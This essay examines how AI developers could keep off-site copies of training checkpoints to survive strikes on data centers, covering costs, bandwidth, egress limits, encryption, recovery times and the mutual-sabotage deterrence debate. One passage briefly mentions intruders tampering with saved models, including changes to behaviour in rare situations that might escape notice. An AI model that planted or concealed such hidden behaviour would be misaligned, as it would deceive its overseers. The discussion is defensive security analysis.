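Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the larger checkpoints. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run spread over several locations in which sending 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 Gb/s. At that speed, 14 TB would take more than two days and 140 TB about three weeks. *ECHO-2* (2026), a system for training with distant machines, was tested with upload limits of 0.3 to 0.8 Gb/s.

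Large data centers have much better connections. An optical fiber can carry many colors of light at once, each a separate channel of 100 Gb/s or more, so even the 311 Gb/s in the table needs only a few channels. Microsoft has connected its site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin with dedicated fiber so that both can work on the same training run. Links for shared training may have to be much faster than links for backup. If two sites exchanged a 2-byte gradient for each of a trillion parameters after every 20-second step, they would need 800 Gb/s in each direction, about 26 times the rate needed for an hourly copy.

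A long-distance link is likely to be slower than the storage inside the cluster. The storage systems in Lockwood's sample took in checkpoints at 50 to 200 gigabytes per second (400 to 1,600 Gb/s). A developer who saves to such a system every few minutes could send only some of those checkpoints over a 100 Gb/s link.

Cloud companies can also copy files for their customers. AWS sells an option for its S3 storage service that aims to copy nearly all new files to another region within 15 minutes. Copying 14 TB in that time requires 124 Gb/s, and 140 TB requires 1.2 Tb/s. The guarantee covers only a limited amount of data, so a developer would have to arrange this much capacity in advance.

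### The price of a copy

Cloud companies typically charge about $0.02 per gigabyte to move data between regions in the United States. The table compares this with the cost of the cluster, using the same two invented training runs and the same computing prices as for storage.

| | 1 trillion parameters, 16,384 chips | 10 trillion parameters, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sending one copy | $280 | $2,800 |
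| One hour of computing at $11.06 per GPU-hour | $181,000 | $1.1 million |
| One hour of computing at a quarter of that price | $45,000 | $277,000 |
| Sending a copy every hour for 90 days | $600,000 | $6 million |

Hourly copies would add between 0.15 and 1 percent to the cost of computing. At the full cloud price, sending the 14 TB checkpoint costs as much as running the cluster for about six seconds. Transfers to other continents can cost several times more, but would still be cheap compared with the computing. A developer with its own fiber pays for the link whether or not it sends anything, so an extra copy costs almost nothing as long as the link has spare capacity.

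### Sending only the changes

If the distant site already has an older copy, the developer may be able to send only what has changed. For the weights alone, this can save about 99 percent of the data during reinforcement learning. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps, each step left about 99 percent of the rounded, 2-byte weights unchanged.

Most weights do change slightly, but the change is lost in rounding. The 2-byte format cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's value. Developers keep updates in reinforcement learning small, often around 0.000003 per step, because larger ones make training unstable. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 26 such updates in the same direction.

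Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, sends the position and new value of each rounded weight that has changed. The receiver overwrites the old values, so its rounded weights exactly match the sender's. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *SparseRL-Sync* and estimate that it also makes transfers about 100 times smaller when 99 percent of the weights stay the same.

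This method only slightly reduces the data needed to copy a full checkpoint. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the gradients were not zero, so nearly all the high-precision weights and running averages change at every step. These weights and averages make up 12 of the 14 bytes per parameter. Even if the developer sent almost none of the rounded weights, copying a 14 TB checkpoint would still mean sending about 12 TB.

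TierCheck's compressed gradients could save more training progress. For a model with one trillion parameters, they come to about 60 GB per step. At 20 seconds per step, sending them all would take 24 Gb/s, somewhat less than sending a full copy every hour. A developer with about 55 Gb/s could send both, and might then be able to restore the run almost to the moment of the strike by loading the last full copy and applying up to 180 steps of gradients in order. If one step were missing, all the later ones would be useless. Han and colleagues did not test this over a long distance.

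Parts of the model that training doesn't change don't have to be saved again each time. *FlashNext-RL* froze some layers and a large lookup table. When exporting the weights, its software writes the files for those parts once or links to the original model's files. A distant backup could work the same way.

### Who already sends models over long distances?

Reinforcement learning has given developers a reason to send new weights to distant sites. The chips that run the model's attempts at its tasks (called inference) can be far from the chips that update the weights, but they need a new version of the weights every few training steps. Otherwise, they would be running an outdated model.

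*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Prime Intellect sent weights to contributors around the world while training a model with 32 billion parameters. The training servers sent the weights in pieces to relay servers, and the contributors' machines began downloading them before the relays had the whole file. Each machine checked the assembled weights against a checksum. If the weights were damaged, the machine discarded them and waited for the next version, since another download would probably finish too late to be useful. The relays kept only the last five versions.

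Composer 2, a programming model from the makers of the code editor Cursor, used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. It has about one trillion parameters and started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training chips uploaded their weight changes to a shared S3 folder after every step. The changes came to only a few gigabytes per step, and training continued during the upload. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights without connecting directly to the training cluster.

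Fireworks AI, which ran those inference clusters, recommends in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* sending a full set of weights from time to time and only the changes in between. It estimates that this reduces traffic between regions by about 94 percent over 50 steps. With the occasional full set, a new cluster doesn't have to apply every change since the start of the run. The company says the changes are typically 3 to 5 percent of the size of the full weights. For a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, that would be 60 to 100 GB, so Composer 2's changes were apparently much smaller than usual or compressed unusually well.

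Other systems could spread copies in the same way. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) can send weight changes to other clusters through shared storage. ECHO-2 arranges distant machines in chains, and each machine passes the weights to the next, so the trainer uploads only a few copies. But reinforcement learning does not always send weights to a distant site. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the training and inference chips are separate but share a fast network, and the weights go directly from one group to the other.

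| System | Where the data goes | Weights | Optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Relays and contributors' machines around the world | Yes | No |
| Composer 2 | Cloud storage, then clusters in the US and Europe | Yes, as changes | No |
| PULSESync | Inference machines, over the public internet | Yes, as changes | No |
| Laguna | Inference chips on the same fast network | Yes | No |
| TierCheck | Nearby storage outside the training servers | Yes | Yes |
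| Solar Open | The cluster's shared storage | Yes | Yes |
| FlashNext-RL | The training server's own drives, for full checkpoints | Yes | Yes |

In these examples, the systems that send data a long way send only weights, and those that save the optimizer state keep it near the chips. Nothing technical prevents a developer from sending both to a distant site. The training software that the Allen Institute for AI published for its OLMo models can upload each checkpoint to cloud storage in another region. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published where they keep the full checkpoints of their leading models.

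The weights at inference sites would still be valuable after a strike. They would probably be only a few steps old, but they would lack the optimizer's running averages and the small adjustments lost in rounding. With common Adam settings, one average mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and the other about the last thousand. A developer could restart both from zero and keep the first updates small until the averages settled, which would probably set the run back much less than losing the weights. Inference sites would not have a recent copy during the earlier phase, when the model learns to predict text, because they do not need constant updates then.

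### Training at more than one site

A developer who trains one model at several sites may get distant copies without making backups. In DiLoCo, a method designed for slow links, each site has its own replica of the model and its own optimizer state, trains alone for a number of steps, and then combines its changes with those of the other sites. If a strike destroyed one site, the others could continue, and the run would lose only that site's work since the last exchange.

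Miahi and Belilovsky also developed a version of DiLoCo in which sites exchange weight changes every eight steps. Each site sends only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights and saves the rest for a later exchange. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each site sent 1.8 GB instead of 30.5 GB, and the models performed as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. The result may not carry over to leading models, which are more than a hundred times larger.

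Other ways of dividing the work give no such protection. If each site trains different layers, a strike on one site removes those layers from the model. If every site has all the weights but only part of the optimizer state, the surviving sites lack the part held at the destroyed one. In both cases the developer needs a backup of each site's share somewhere else.

### Each copy is another target for thieves

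Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and someone with a full checkpoint can also continue training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) defines five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND warns that thieves can still steal a well-protected developer's weights if less secure copies exist. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists such copies among ways to bypass a developer's main defenses.

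From SL3 upward, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. No more than 20 people should be able to copy them, and several people, including a senior executive, should approve each full copy. Hourly backups would need 2,160 approvals in 90 days, so the developer would have to approve the backup process once instead, with a fixed destination and number of copies.

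Limits on outgoing data conflict with backups more directly. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes such limits because weights, unlike emails or source code, are very large files. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The text a model writes for users takes up far less space than its weights, so a low limit might not hinder those users.

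At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit all outgoing data to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, the limit would be 100 GB a year, and a 14 TB checkpoint would take 140 years to send. Even sending only weight changes, as with Composer 2, would use up the year's allowance in 20 steps if the changes came to 5 GB per step.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought the limits would prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. RAND's study focuses on theft and doesn't cover whether the developer could still access the weights after an attack, so it doesn't compare the benefits of the limits with the need for backups.

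Anthropic began using a milder form of bandwidth limit in 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the data leaving the systems that hold the company's weights. The controls can also block unusual traffic that looks like theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights without being noticed. It also requires two people to authorize access to the weights.

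Such controls are designed to detect regular uploads of many terabytes, so a developer would have to make an exception for backups. The exception can be narrow, allowing only encrypted data of the expected size, sent on schedule to one address. Hackers who took over the backup software might still use this route, so two people should have to approve any change to the address or the encryption keys.

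### Encryption and keys

A backup is easier to protect than a copy in use because it can stay encrypted until the developer needs it, while an inference site has to decrypt the weights to run the model. RAND recommends strong encryption for stored weights from SL2 upward, with the keys in a dedicated management system. If the storage site never has the keys, someone who steals its drives can't read the data.

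The encryption keys must also survive the strike. A typical key is only 32 bytes, but if the only copy was in the destroyed building, the off-site checkpoint can't be decrypted. Keeping a second copy elsewhere conflicts with RAND's advice for SL5, which rules out alternative ways to recover a key because thieves could use them too. One compromise is to divide the key among three people or sites so that any two can reconstruct it. A single strike or theft would then neither destroy the key nor expose it.

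Encryption does not stop an attacker from deleting or damaging a backup. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises developers to guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most sensitive systems and to prepare for "checkpoint poisoning", in which someone tampers with a saved model. The developer could detect the change with a digital signature, but would need another good copy to recover.

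The strictest published rules would largely prevent developers from sending checkpoints over a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building or campus with no direct network connection to any other enclave. Transfers above a low limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Less sensitive systems at different sites could communicate through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies in case one has a flaw. The standard is a first draft and leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states.

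Drives delivered by road can carry enough data. Delivering a 140 TB checkpoint once a day on three 60 TB drives moves as much data as a 13 Gb/s link running continuously. But each copy is hours old when it arrives and, with daily deliveries, would be more than a day old by the time the next one came.

Most developers probably do not work under such rules yet. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, which would still let them send encrypted checkpoints over a network. Thiergart and colleagues intend their standard mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would have the strongest reason to attack at that stage, so the developers most likely to face a strike may also have the slowest backups.

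## How much training progress would a strike erase?

A developer that copies its checkpoint off-site hourly would lose about an hour of training in a strike, and one that copies it daily would lose about half a day. Either loss would average less than 1 percent of a 90-day run. The loss could still reach weeks or months if the developer had no off-site copy, or if someone deleted or damaged the copies before the attack.

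### The age of the newest copy

Suppose a developer starts a new off-site copy every T hours, and each copy takes D hours to arrive. As with a slow save to the cluster's own storage, the newest complete copy is then between D and D + T hours old. A strike is equally likely at any moment, so

average lost progress = D + T/2

maximum lost progress = D + T

For example, suppose copies start on the hour and take 19 minutes. If a strike comes at 10:18, the 10:00 copy is still incomplete, so the developer must resume from the 9:00 copy and loses 78 minutes of training. If the strike comes at 10:20, the 10:00 copy is complete and the loss is only 20 minutes. Epoch AI uses the same half-interval average for ordinary chip failures. Sending the copy to a distant site adds the delay D.

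D has to include all the time between the moment a checkpoint captures and the moment the distant site has a complete copy, including any wait before the upload starts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a system where such a wait can occur. The training software saves a full checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job then uploads the finished checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. The largest model, with about 375 billion parameters, took 450,000 steps to learn to predict text. If that had taken 90 days, the software would have saved a checkpoint about every 72 minutes, and the newest one might already have been 72 minutes old when the upload job started.

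The table shows the loss for three versions of a hypothetical 90-day run on 100,000 chips, which would use 216 million GPU-hours. All three use a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The lower price, $2 per GPU-hour, is a round figure for a developer's own costs, and the higher one is the cloud price used earlier.

| | 14 TB, sent hourly | 140 TB, sent continuously | 14 TB, sent daily |
|---|---|---|---|
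| Time between copies (T) | 1 hour | 3.1 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to arrive (D) | 0.3 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Average loss | 0.8 hours | 4.7 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Maximum loss | 1.3 hours | 6.2 hours | 24.3 hours |
| Average loss in GPU-hours | 81,000 | 470,000 | 1.2 million |
| Average loss at $2 per GPU-hour | $160,000 | $930,000 | $2.5 million |
| Average loss at $11.06 per GPU-hour | $900,000 | $5.2 million | $14 million |
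| Average share of the run | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Maximum share of the run | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

For the 140 TB checkpoint, the speed of the link limits how often copies can be sent, because each copy can start only when the previous one has arrived. A link ten times as fast would cut the average loss from 4.7 hours to 28 minutes. It would make almost no difference to the developer that sends one copy a day, because that developer's loss comes almost entirely from the wait between copies.

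An attacker who knew the schedule could strike just before a copy arrived and cause the maximum loss instead of the average. This would nearly double the loss with daily copies and raise it by about 60 percent with hourly copies.

During reinforcement learning, the formula slightly understates the loss, because a strike would also destroy attempts that the model had not yet learned from. In the training run for the Beam model, a failure of the training servers erased at most two steps of progress, because the developers saved a checkpoint every two steps. But the servers that ran the attempts also stored the finished ones, and shutting those servers down could erase them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, an attempt interrupted by a failure on those servers had to restart from its original prompt.

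### How often would a developer choose to copy?

A developer that wanted only to minimize its costs would weigh the price of each copy against the computing it would have to repeat after a strike. Let K be the cost of one copy, V the cost of running the cluster for an hour, and r the chance of a strike in any given hour. Then

expected cost per hour = K/T + rV(D + T/2)

This is the Young/Daly problem with money in place of time, and the same method gives the best interval:

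T = √(2K/(rV))

D does not affect the best interval, because a slow transfer adds the same loss however often the developer sends a copy.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risk of a strike. Sending 14 TB costs about $280 at typical cloud prices, and 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost $200,000 an hour. A strike risk of 1 percent a year is about one in 880,000 per hour. With these inputs, the best interval between copies is about 50 hours. The next table adds higher risks and a checkpoint ten times as large, which costs $2,800 to send.

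| Risk of a strike | Best interval, 14 TB | Average loss | Best interval, 140 TB | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50 hours | 25 hours | 157 hours | 81 hours |
| 10% a year | 16 hours | 8 hours | 50 hours | 28 hours |
| 1% a day | 2.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours |

So a developer that thought a strike unlikely could reasonably send a copy every two days, or once a week for a very large model, but it would save little. Each hourly copy of the 14 TB checkpoint costs $280, or 0.14 percent of the $200,000 of computing done in that hour. Over a 90-day run with $432 million of computing, hourly copies would cost about $600,000, compared with $12,000 for copies every two days. The copies also protect against fires, floods and administrators' mistakes, so the total risk they cover is higher than the risk of a strike alone. For a developer with spare capacity on its own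 fiber, K is close to zero, and it may as well copy continuously.

The calculation also counts only the cost of repeating lost training, not the harm from finishing later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the stakes as total, with permanent dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. If a government believed this and had a rival close behind, it could value a lost hour at far more than $200,000. At $20 million an hour and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best interval between copies of the 14 TB checkpoint would be 5 hours. Hourly copying would be optimal only if a lost hour were valued at about $490 million, or $49 million if the risk were 10 percent a year.

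A developer could also start copying more often when a conflict seemed likely, or send one last copy when it received a warning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when the operator needs its chips for other services. An air-raid warning could trigger a similar save, but the copy would have to leave the site before the strike. At 100 gigabits per second, sending 14 TB takes 19 minutes and sending 140 TB takes about three hours. The warning before an attack by slow drones might be long enough to send the smaller checkpoint, but the warning before a ballistic missile strike probably would not be.

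### Missing, incomplete and untested copies

If the developer has no off-site copy, a strike at a random point in the 90-day run erases 45 days of training on average, and almost all 90 at worst. The average loss is 108 million GPU-hours, or $216 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is more than 1,300 times the average loss with hourly copies.

As long as an earlier copy is good, each unusable copy after it adds only one backup interval to the loss. With hourly off-site copies, two bad ones in a row would raise the average loss from 0.8 to 2.8 hours.

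Completion markers like TierCheck's keep the software from using a copy that has only partly arrived. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's checkpointing library uses such markers too.

A mistake that affects every copy is much more serious. For instance, the upload job might leave out some of the optimizer files, or the developer might have lost the encryption key. Hundreds of copies could then arrive on schedule, and none of them would work. Engineers can detect such a mistake with a restore test, in which they load a copy on separate machines, continue training for a few steps and compare the model's errors with those of the original run at the same steps. A close match shows that the copy contains everything it should.

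Such a test is cheap. Training a model with one trillion parameters takes about 16 TB of chip memory, plus some for intermediate results. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB, so about 200 of them should be enough. Two hours on 200 chips would cost $800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

A small test cannot show how long a full-size restart would take. On the Solar Open cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared when about 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. One startup took more than eight hours because the servers were competing for the same files. Even on this familiar cluster, only a third of the 12 series of automatic restart attempts resumed training, according to *From Detection to Recovery*. A developer that depends on a second cluster would learn more from an occasional full-size restart, though this would interrupt that cluster's other work for a few hours.

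### Attacks on the copies themselves

An attacker that hits several sites can destroy the off-site copy along with the original, as happened to some customers' data in the strikes on the Gulf and Russian data centers. The developer then loses all progress made since the newest surviving copy. A developer could send hourly copies to a second site and a daily copy to a third site much farther away. If the first two sites were destroyed, the average loss would be 12.3 hours of training. The daily copy would cost about $280, compared with $4.8 million a day to run the cluster.

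Distance does not protect a copy from someone who can delete it over the network. If the cluster's backup software uses an account that can also erase old copies, anyone who takes over that account could erase the copies at every site shortly before a strike, and the developer would then lose the whole run.

The main defense is to let the cluster's account add new copies but not change or delete old ones. A separate account, with its own credentials and administrators, should control deletion. Many storage services can also write-protect a file for a fixed period, during which even an administrator cannot remove it. An intruder might still stop new copies from going out, so the distant site should raise an alarm when a copy is late. With hourly copies, each hour that the interruption goes unnoticed adds an hour of training to the possible loss.

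Write-protected copies take up storage that the developer cannot reuse until the protection period ends. A developer that protects hourly copies for two days and then keeps one per day until it is 30 days old would have 76 copies, or about 1,100 TB for a 14 TB checkpoint. At late-2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about $43,000, not counting the servers to run them.

The developer needs the older copies because a chip's numerical errors or an intruder's tampering can go unnoticed for days. If the corruption began five days before a strike and the developer has one copy for each day, the newest clean copy is between five and six days old. Most of that loss would have happened without the strike, since the developer would have had to discard the corrupted training anyway. But if the distant site held only the newest copy, that copy would be corrupted too, and the strike would destroy all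 the clean checkpoints at the training site, so the developer would lose the whole run.

MIRI argues that a developer would probably notice interference long before the end of training, because engineers measure a model's performance closely. The developer could then return to the last good checkpoint. This is plausible for damage that makes the model's predictions worse. An intruder who changed only how the model behaves in rare situations might escape notice for much longer, perhaps longer than the developer keeps old copies.

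Training runs also need older checkpoints when there has been no attack. While the largest K2-Horizon model was training, its prediction error sometimes jumped. The team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went back further. The longest rollback was 4,217 steps, which would be about 20 hours in a 90-day run.

The newest copy may not be enough. In one episode, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The software repeatedly restarted the run from step 199,500, and the error jumped at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that reached it. The jumps stopped only after the team went back to step 196,000. Later, the software restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a return to step 200,000 got the run past the problem. If a strike had left only the checkpoint from step 200,500, the team might have had to change the training data or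 settings to continue.

The team kept roughly one checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, which would be about one a day in a 90-day run, and deleted most of the others over time. A similar set stored off-site, along with all the copies from the last day or two, would have been enough for every rollback in this model's training.

### Resuming from the weights alone

If the weights were all that survived, for example at a distant inference site, the developer would have to rebuild the optimizer's running averages. The evidence suggests this would set the run back by hours rather than weeks.

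The K2 Team deliberately discarded the optimizer state of its largest model after 210,000 steps, when it changed the mix of training data, but kept the weights. It then raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from almost zero to its normal value over 1,000 steps. Training continued for another 240,000 steps, with fewer rollbacks than before. Even if the model had learned nothing in those 1,000 steps, the lost progress would be 0.2 percent of all steps, or about 5 hours of a 90-day run. The average error rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, but the data had changed too, so the rise does not measure the effect of losing the optimizer state.

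*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) better isolates the effect of losing the optimizer state. The researchers took a model trained on 300 billion tokens and continued its training twice, once with the old optimizer state and once without it. The two versions differed slightly at first, but their errors were about the same after 40 billion more tokens. But both restarted with a low learning rate, so the experiment does not compare either version with an uninterrupted run.

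The old averages matter so little because they fade quickly. In this experiment and in K2-Horizon, the average of the squared gradients kept 95 percent of its old value at each step, so only 0.6 percent of the original remained after 100 steps. Some developers keep 99.9 percent instead, which leaves 37 percent after 1,000 steps, so they would need longer to rebuild the average.

*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) studied training on computers that lose power on a schedule, such as those on satellites. On a small GPT-2 language model, resuming with the full training state gave exactly the same result as never stopping. Discarding the optimizer state at every interruption raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.32 to 0.76 from about 24.9, or 1 to 3 percent. A strike would probably do less harm, because the run would lose its optimizer state only once.

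*LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving out the optimizer state can cause large jumps in the error when training resumes. Raising the learning rate gradually, as the K2 Team did, makes such jumps less likely.

Clearing the averages helps in some runs. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied runs that save memory by storing each average in 2 bytes or less. When each update keeps 99.9 percent of the old average of the squared gradients, the change is so small that they estimate rounding cancels about 95 percent of updates at 2 bytes. The average becomes outdated, and resetting it to zero lets it adapt again. They found resets much less useful when the averages were stored at full precision.

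None of these experiments started from heavily rounded weights, such as the 4-bit files some developers release. Starting from those could set training back further.

### Loading the checkpoint onto a different cluster

The replacement cluster will rarely have the same number of chips as the destroyed one, so even an intact checkpoint can be unreadable at first. If 16,000 chips each saved a part of the model and only 10,000 are available to load them, the number of parts no longer matches the number of chips. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular training software often stopped with an error when this happened.

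Lian and colleagues convert the checkpoint into a form that does not depend on the cluster. For each block of weights, the software joins the parts from the different chips and writes three files: one with the high-precision weights and one for each of Adam's two running averages. It can then divide these files among any number of chips. The conversion runs only when needed, so it does not slow ordinary saves. They report that training continued without loss of quality and that the method had been used to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-3.

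Developers now routinely redistribute checkpoints to fit a different arrangement of chips. According to *ByteCheckpoint* (2024), ByteDance's training platform had to do this 1,870 times in six months to resume the first phase of training, and another 13,080 times when models moved from one phase of training to the next.

Redistribution can also be fast. Gaffney and colleagues saved a 70-billion-parameter model laid out for 128 chips and loaded it onto 32. This took 34 seconds with the ordinary file layout and 14 seconds with the data stored in smaller blocks. With larger blocks, a chip often has to read data it doesn't need. A frontier checkpoint is many times larger, but a large cluster also has many more servers to read it.

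About halfway through training Mellum 2, its developers moved the run from 32 servers to 16 and kept the total batch size the same, so each update still used the same amount of text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shift in one measurement, caused by how the software added up its numbers, but no material effect on training quality. With half as many similar chips, each step takes about twice as long, so repeating lost progress does too.

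To resume on another cluster, a run must also carry over its position in the training data. *Zephon* (2026) describes software that divides the data into many streams and assigns some to each chip. On a cluster of a different size, a chip may receive streams it did not have before, so the checkpoint must record the position in every stream in a form that all the chips can read.

The new cluster also needs the training data. The K2 Team released 21.6 TB of training data, about four times the size of a full checkpoint of its largest model. But most of the data stay the same during a run, so a developer can send them to the second site once, before training starts. If the developer also stores its off-site checkpoints there, it will not have to send those checkpoints over a long-distance link after the strike.

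These examples mainly concern changes in the number of chips. Chips from a different manufacturer would also need different low-level software, and adapting and testing it could take much longer than loading the checkpoint. That work would delay the restart but would not erase any more progress. A developer could do much of it in advance by occasionally running a test on the second cluster.

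## Does a surviving checkpoint weaken the threat of sabotage?

A surviving checkpoint weakens the threat to destroy a single cluster if the developer can continue training on other chips. It helps much less against an attack on most of a country's AI chips and the factories that make them. Such an attack would delay AI development by an estimated one to five years, according to a 2026 model, while a developer that sends copies off-site every hour would lose about an hour of training.

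### Delay or denial

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm that would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, relies mainly on denial. MIRI argues that sabotage would only slow an AI project, and that a delay would not deter a state that saw the stakes as total. Such a state might respond only to threats against targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

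Checkpoints support this argument, though MIRI's point about returning to the last good version applies only to tampering. For attacks on hardware, the essay relies on attackers finding it hard to reach enough of the hardware. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A country's AI chips vary in type and belong to different organizations, so their operators could probably switch off the power before malware reached most of the chips. Attackers would also struggle to hit enough sites with missiles and drones.

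Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about physical attacks in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They write that a country could rebuild its data centers or move training to other facilities. They do not mention checkpoints, but the interrupted run can continue at the new facility only if a checkpoint survived.

Strategy games have produced similar results. MIRI reports that in two exercises about superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress on both sides but did not stop it. The essay says its author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small. A game's outcome also depends on how much damage its designers think sabotage would do, so it is weak evidence about real attacks.

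Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. Off-site copies seem to make continuing even more attractive, because the state would keep the unfinished model after an attack. But continuing also puts the state's hardware at risk. It could lose sites worth tens of billions of dollars even if its checkpoints survive, whereas backing down would let it keep its clusters and use them for less threatening work.

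### Is a delay enough?

MAIM's threat of sabotage remains serious even if its supporters accept everything critics might say about checkpoints. A checkpoint preserves completed training but does not supply the chips, power and buildings needed to continue. In the earlier example of a 100-day run, the developer lost only three hours of training but finished 70 days late.

This reply fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view of the hardware, though they do not discuss checkpoints. They argue that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but the time and money this takes would slow it down in a race.

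They also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable and verifiable arrangement. Even if a rival kept racing, it would have to spend resources on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Specific threats against fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion", might also push the rival toward safer methods.

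It is useful to compare the delay a strike causes with the leading country's head start. If a strike sets the leader back by more than its lead, the rival can catch up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses six months as a threshold instead, counting sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI by at least that long.

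Lost progress alone would rarely delay a project by six months. With hourly off-site copies, the average loss is about 0.02 percent of that time. Without an off-site copy, a developer that lost its cluster on the last day of a 90-day run would have to repeat three months of training. Only a run longer than six months could lose six months of progress. For most current runs, an attacker would therefore have to destroy capacity to cause a six-month delay, even if the developer had neglected its backups. This calculation does not appear in any of these sources, but it suggests that checkpoints matter less to the debate than they first appear to.

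Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying three rough personal estimates: a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Delaney doubts the last step partly because American developers might continue in underground data centers or spread training over many sites. Off-site copies would make this easier, but preparing the sites would still take a lot of time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime.

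### How long would a country need to recover?

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Felix Choussat modeled how much attacks on computing hardware would delay the United States and China. The model starts with the effective computing power needed to train an AI at a given level, such as one that outperforms human AI researchers. Effective computing power combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm halves the calculations needed, the same chips provide twice as much effective computing power.

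Choussat then combined a forecast of the world's computing power with Epoch AI's data on large clusters to estimate what each country would have. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because Choussat assumes the United States cuts off some of China's chip imports, smuggling and remote access. The model also includes faster algorithms. Developing these partly depends on having chips for experiments, so losing chips in an attack also slows research. Choussat removed some of the chips, ran the forecast again and measured how much later the country reached its target.

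Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing AI chips had surprisingly little effect, because new chips soon replaced them. For example, suppose a country's computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it without slowing the production of new chips. After one year, the country has 10 percent more computing power than it had before the attack. It reaches twice its original level only about six months later than it would have without the attack.

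Attacks on the few factories that make and package advanced chips caused a peak delay almost ten times as long. But they worked best early, before there was much evidence of dangerous AI. By the time a rival had that evidence, the defending country would already have installed most of the chips it needed. Attacking data centers and factories together kept the strikes effective for longer. The longest delays came from a campaign that destroyed 90 percent of the existing chips and then 90 percent of the new ones every month.

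Overall, Choussat estimates a delay of about one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model caused a delay of more than three years. Either way, the delay is far longer than the progress lost from a training run. One year is about 11,000 times the average loss with hourly off-site copies and 700 times the loss with daily copies. With no off-site copy, a 90-day run would lose 45 days on average, which is still only an eighth of a year.

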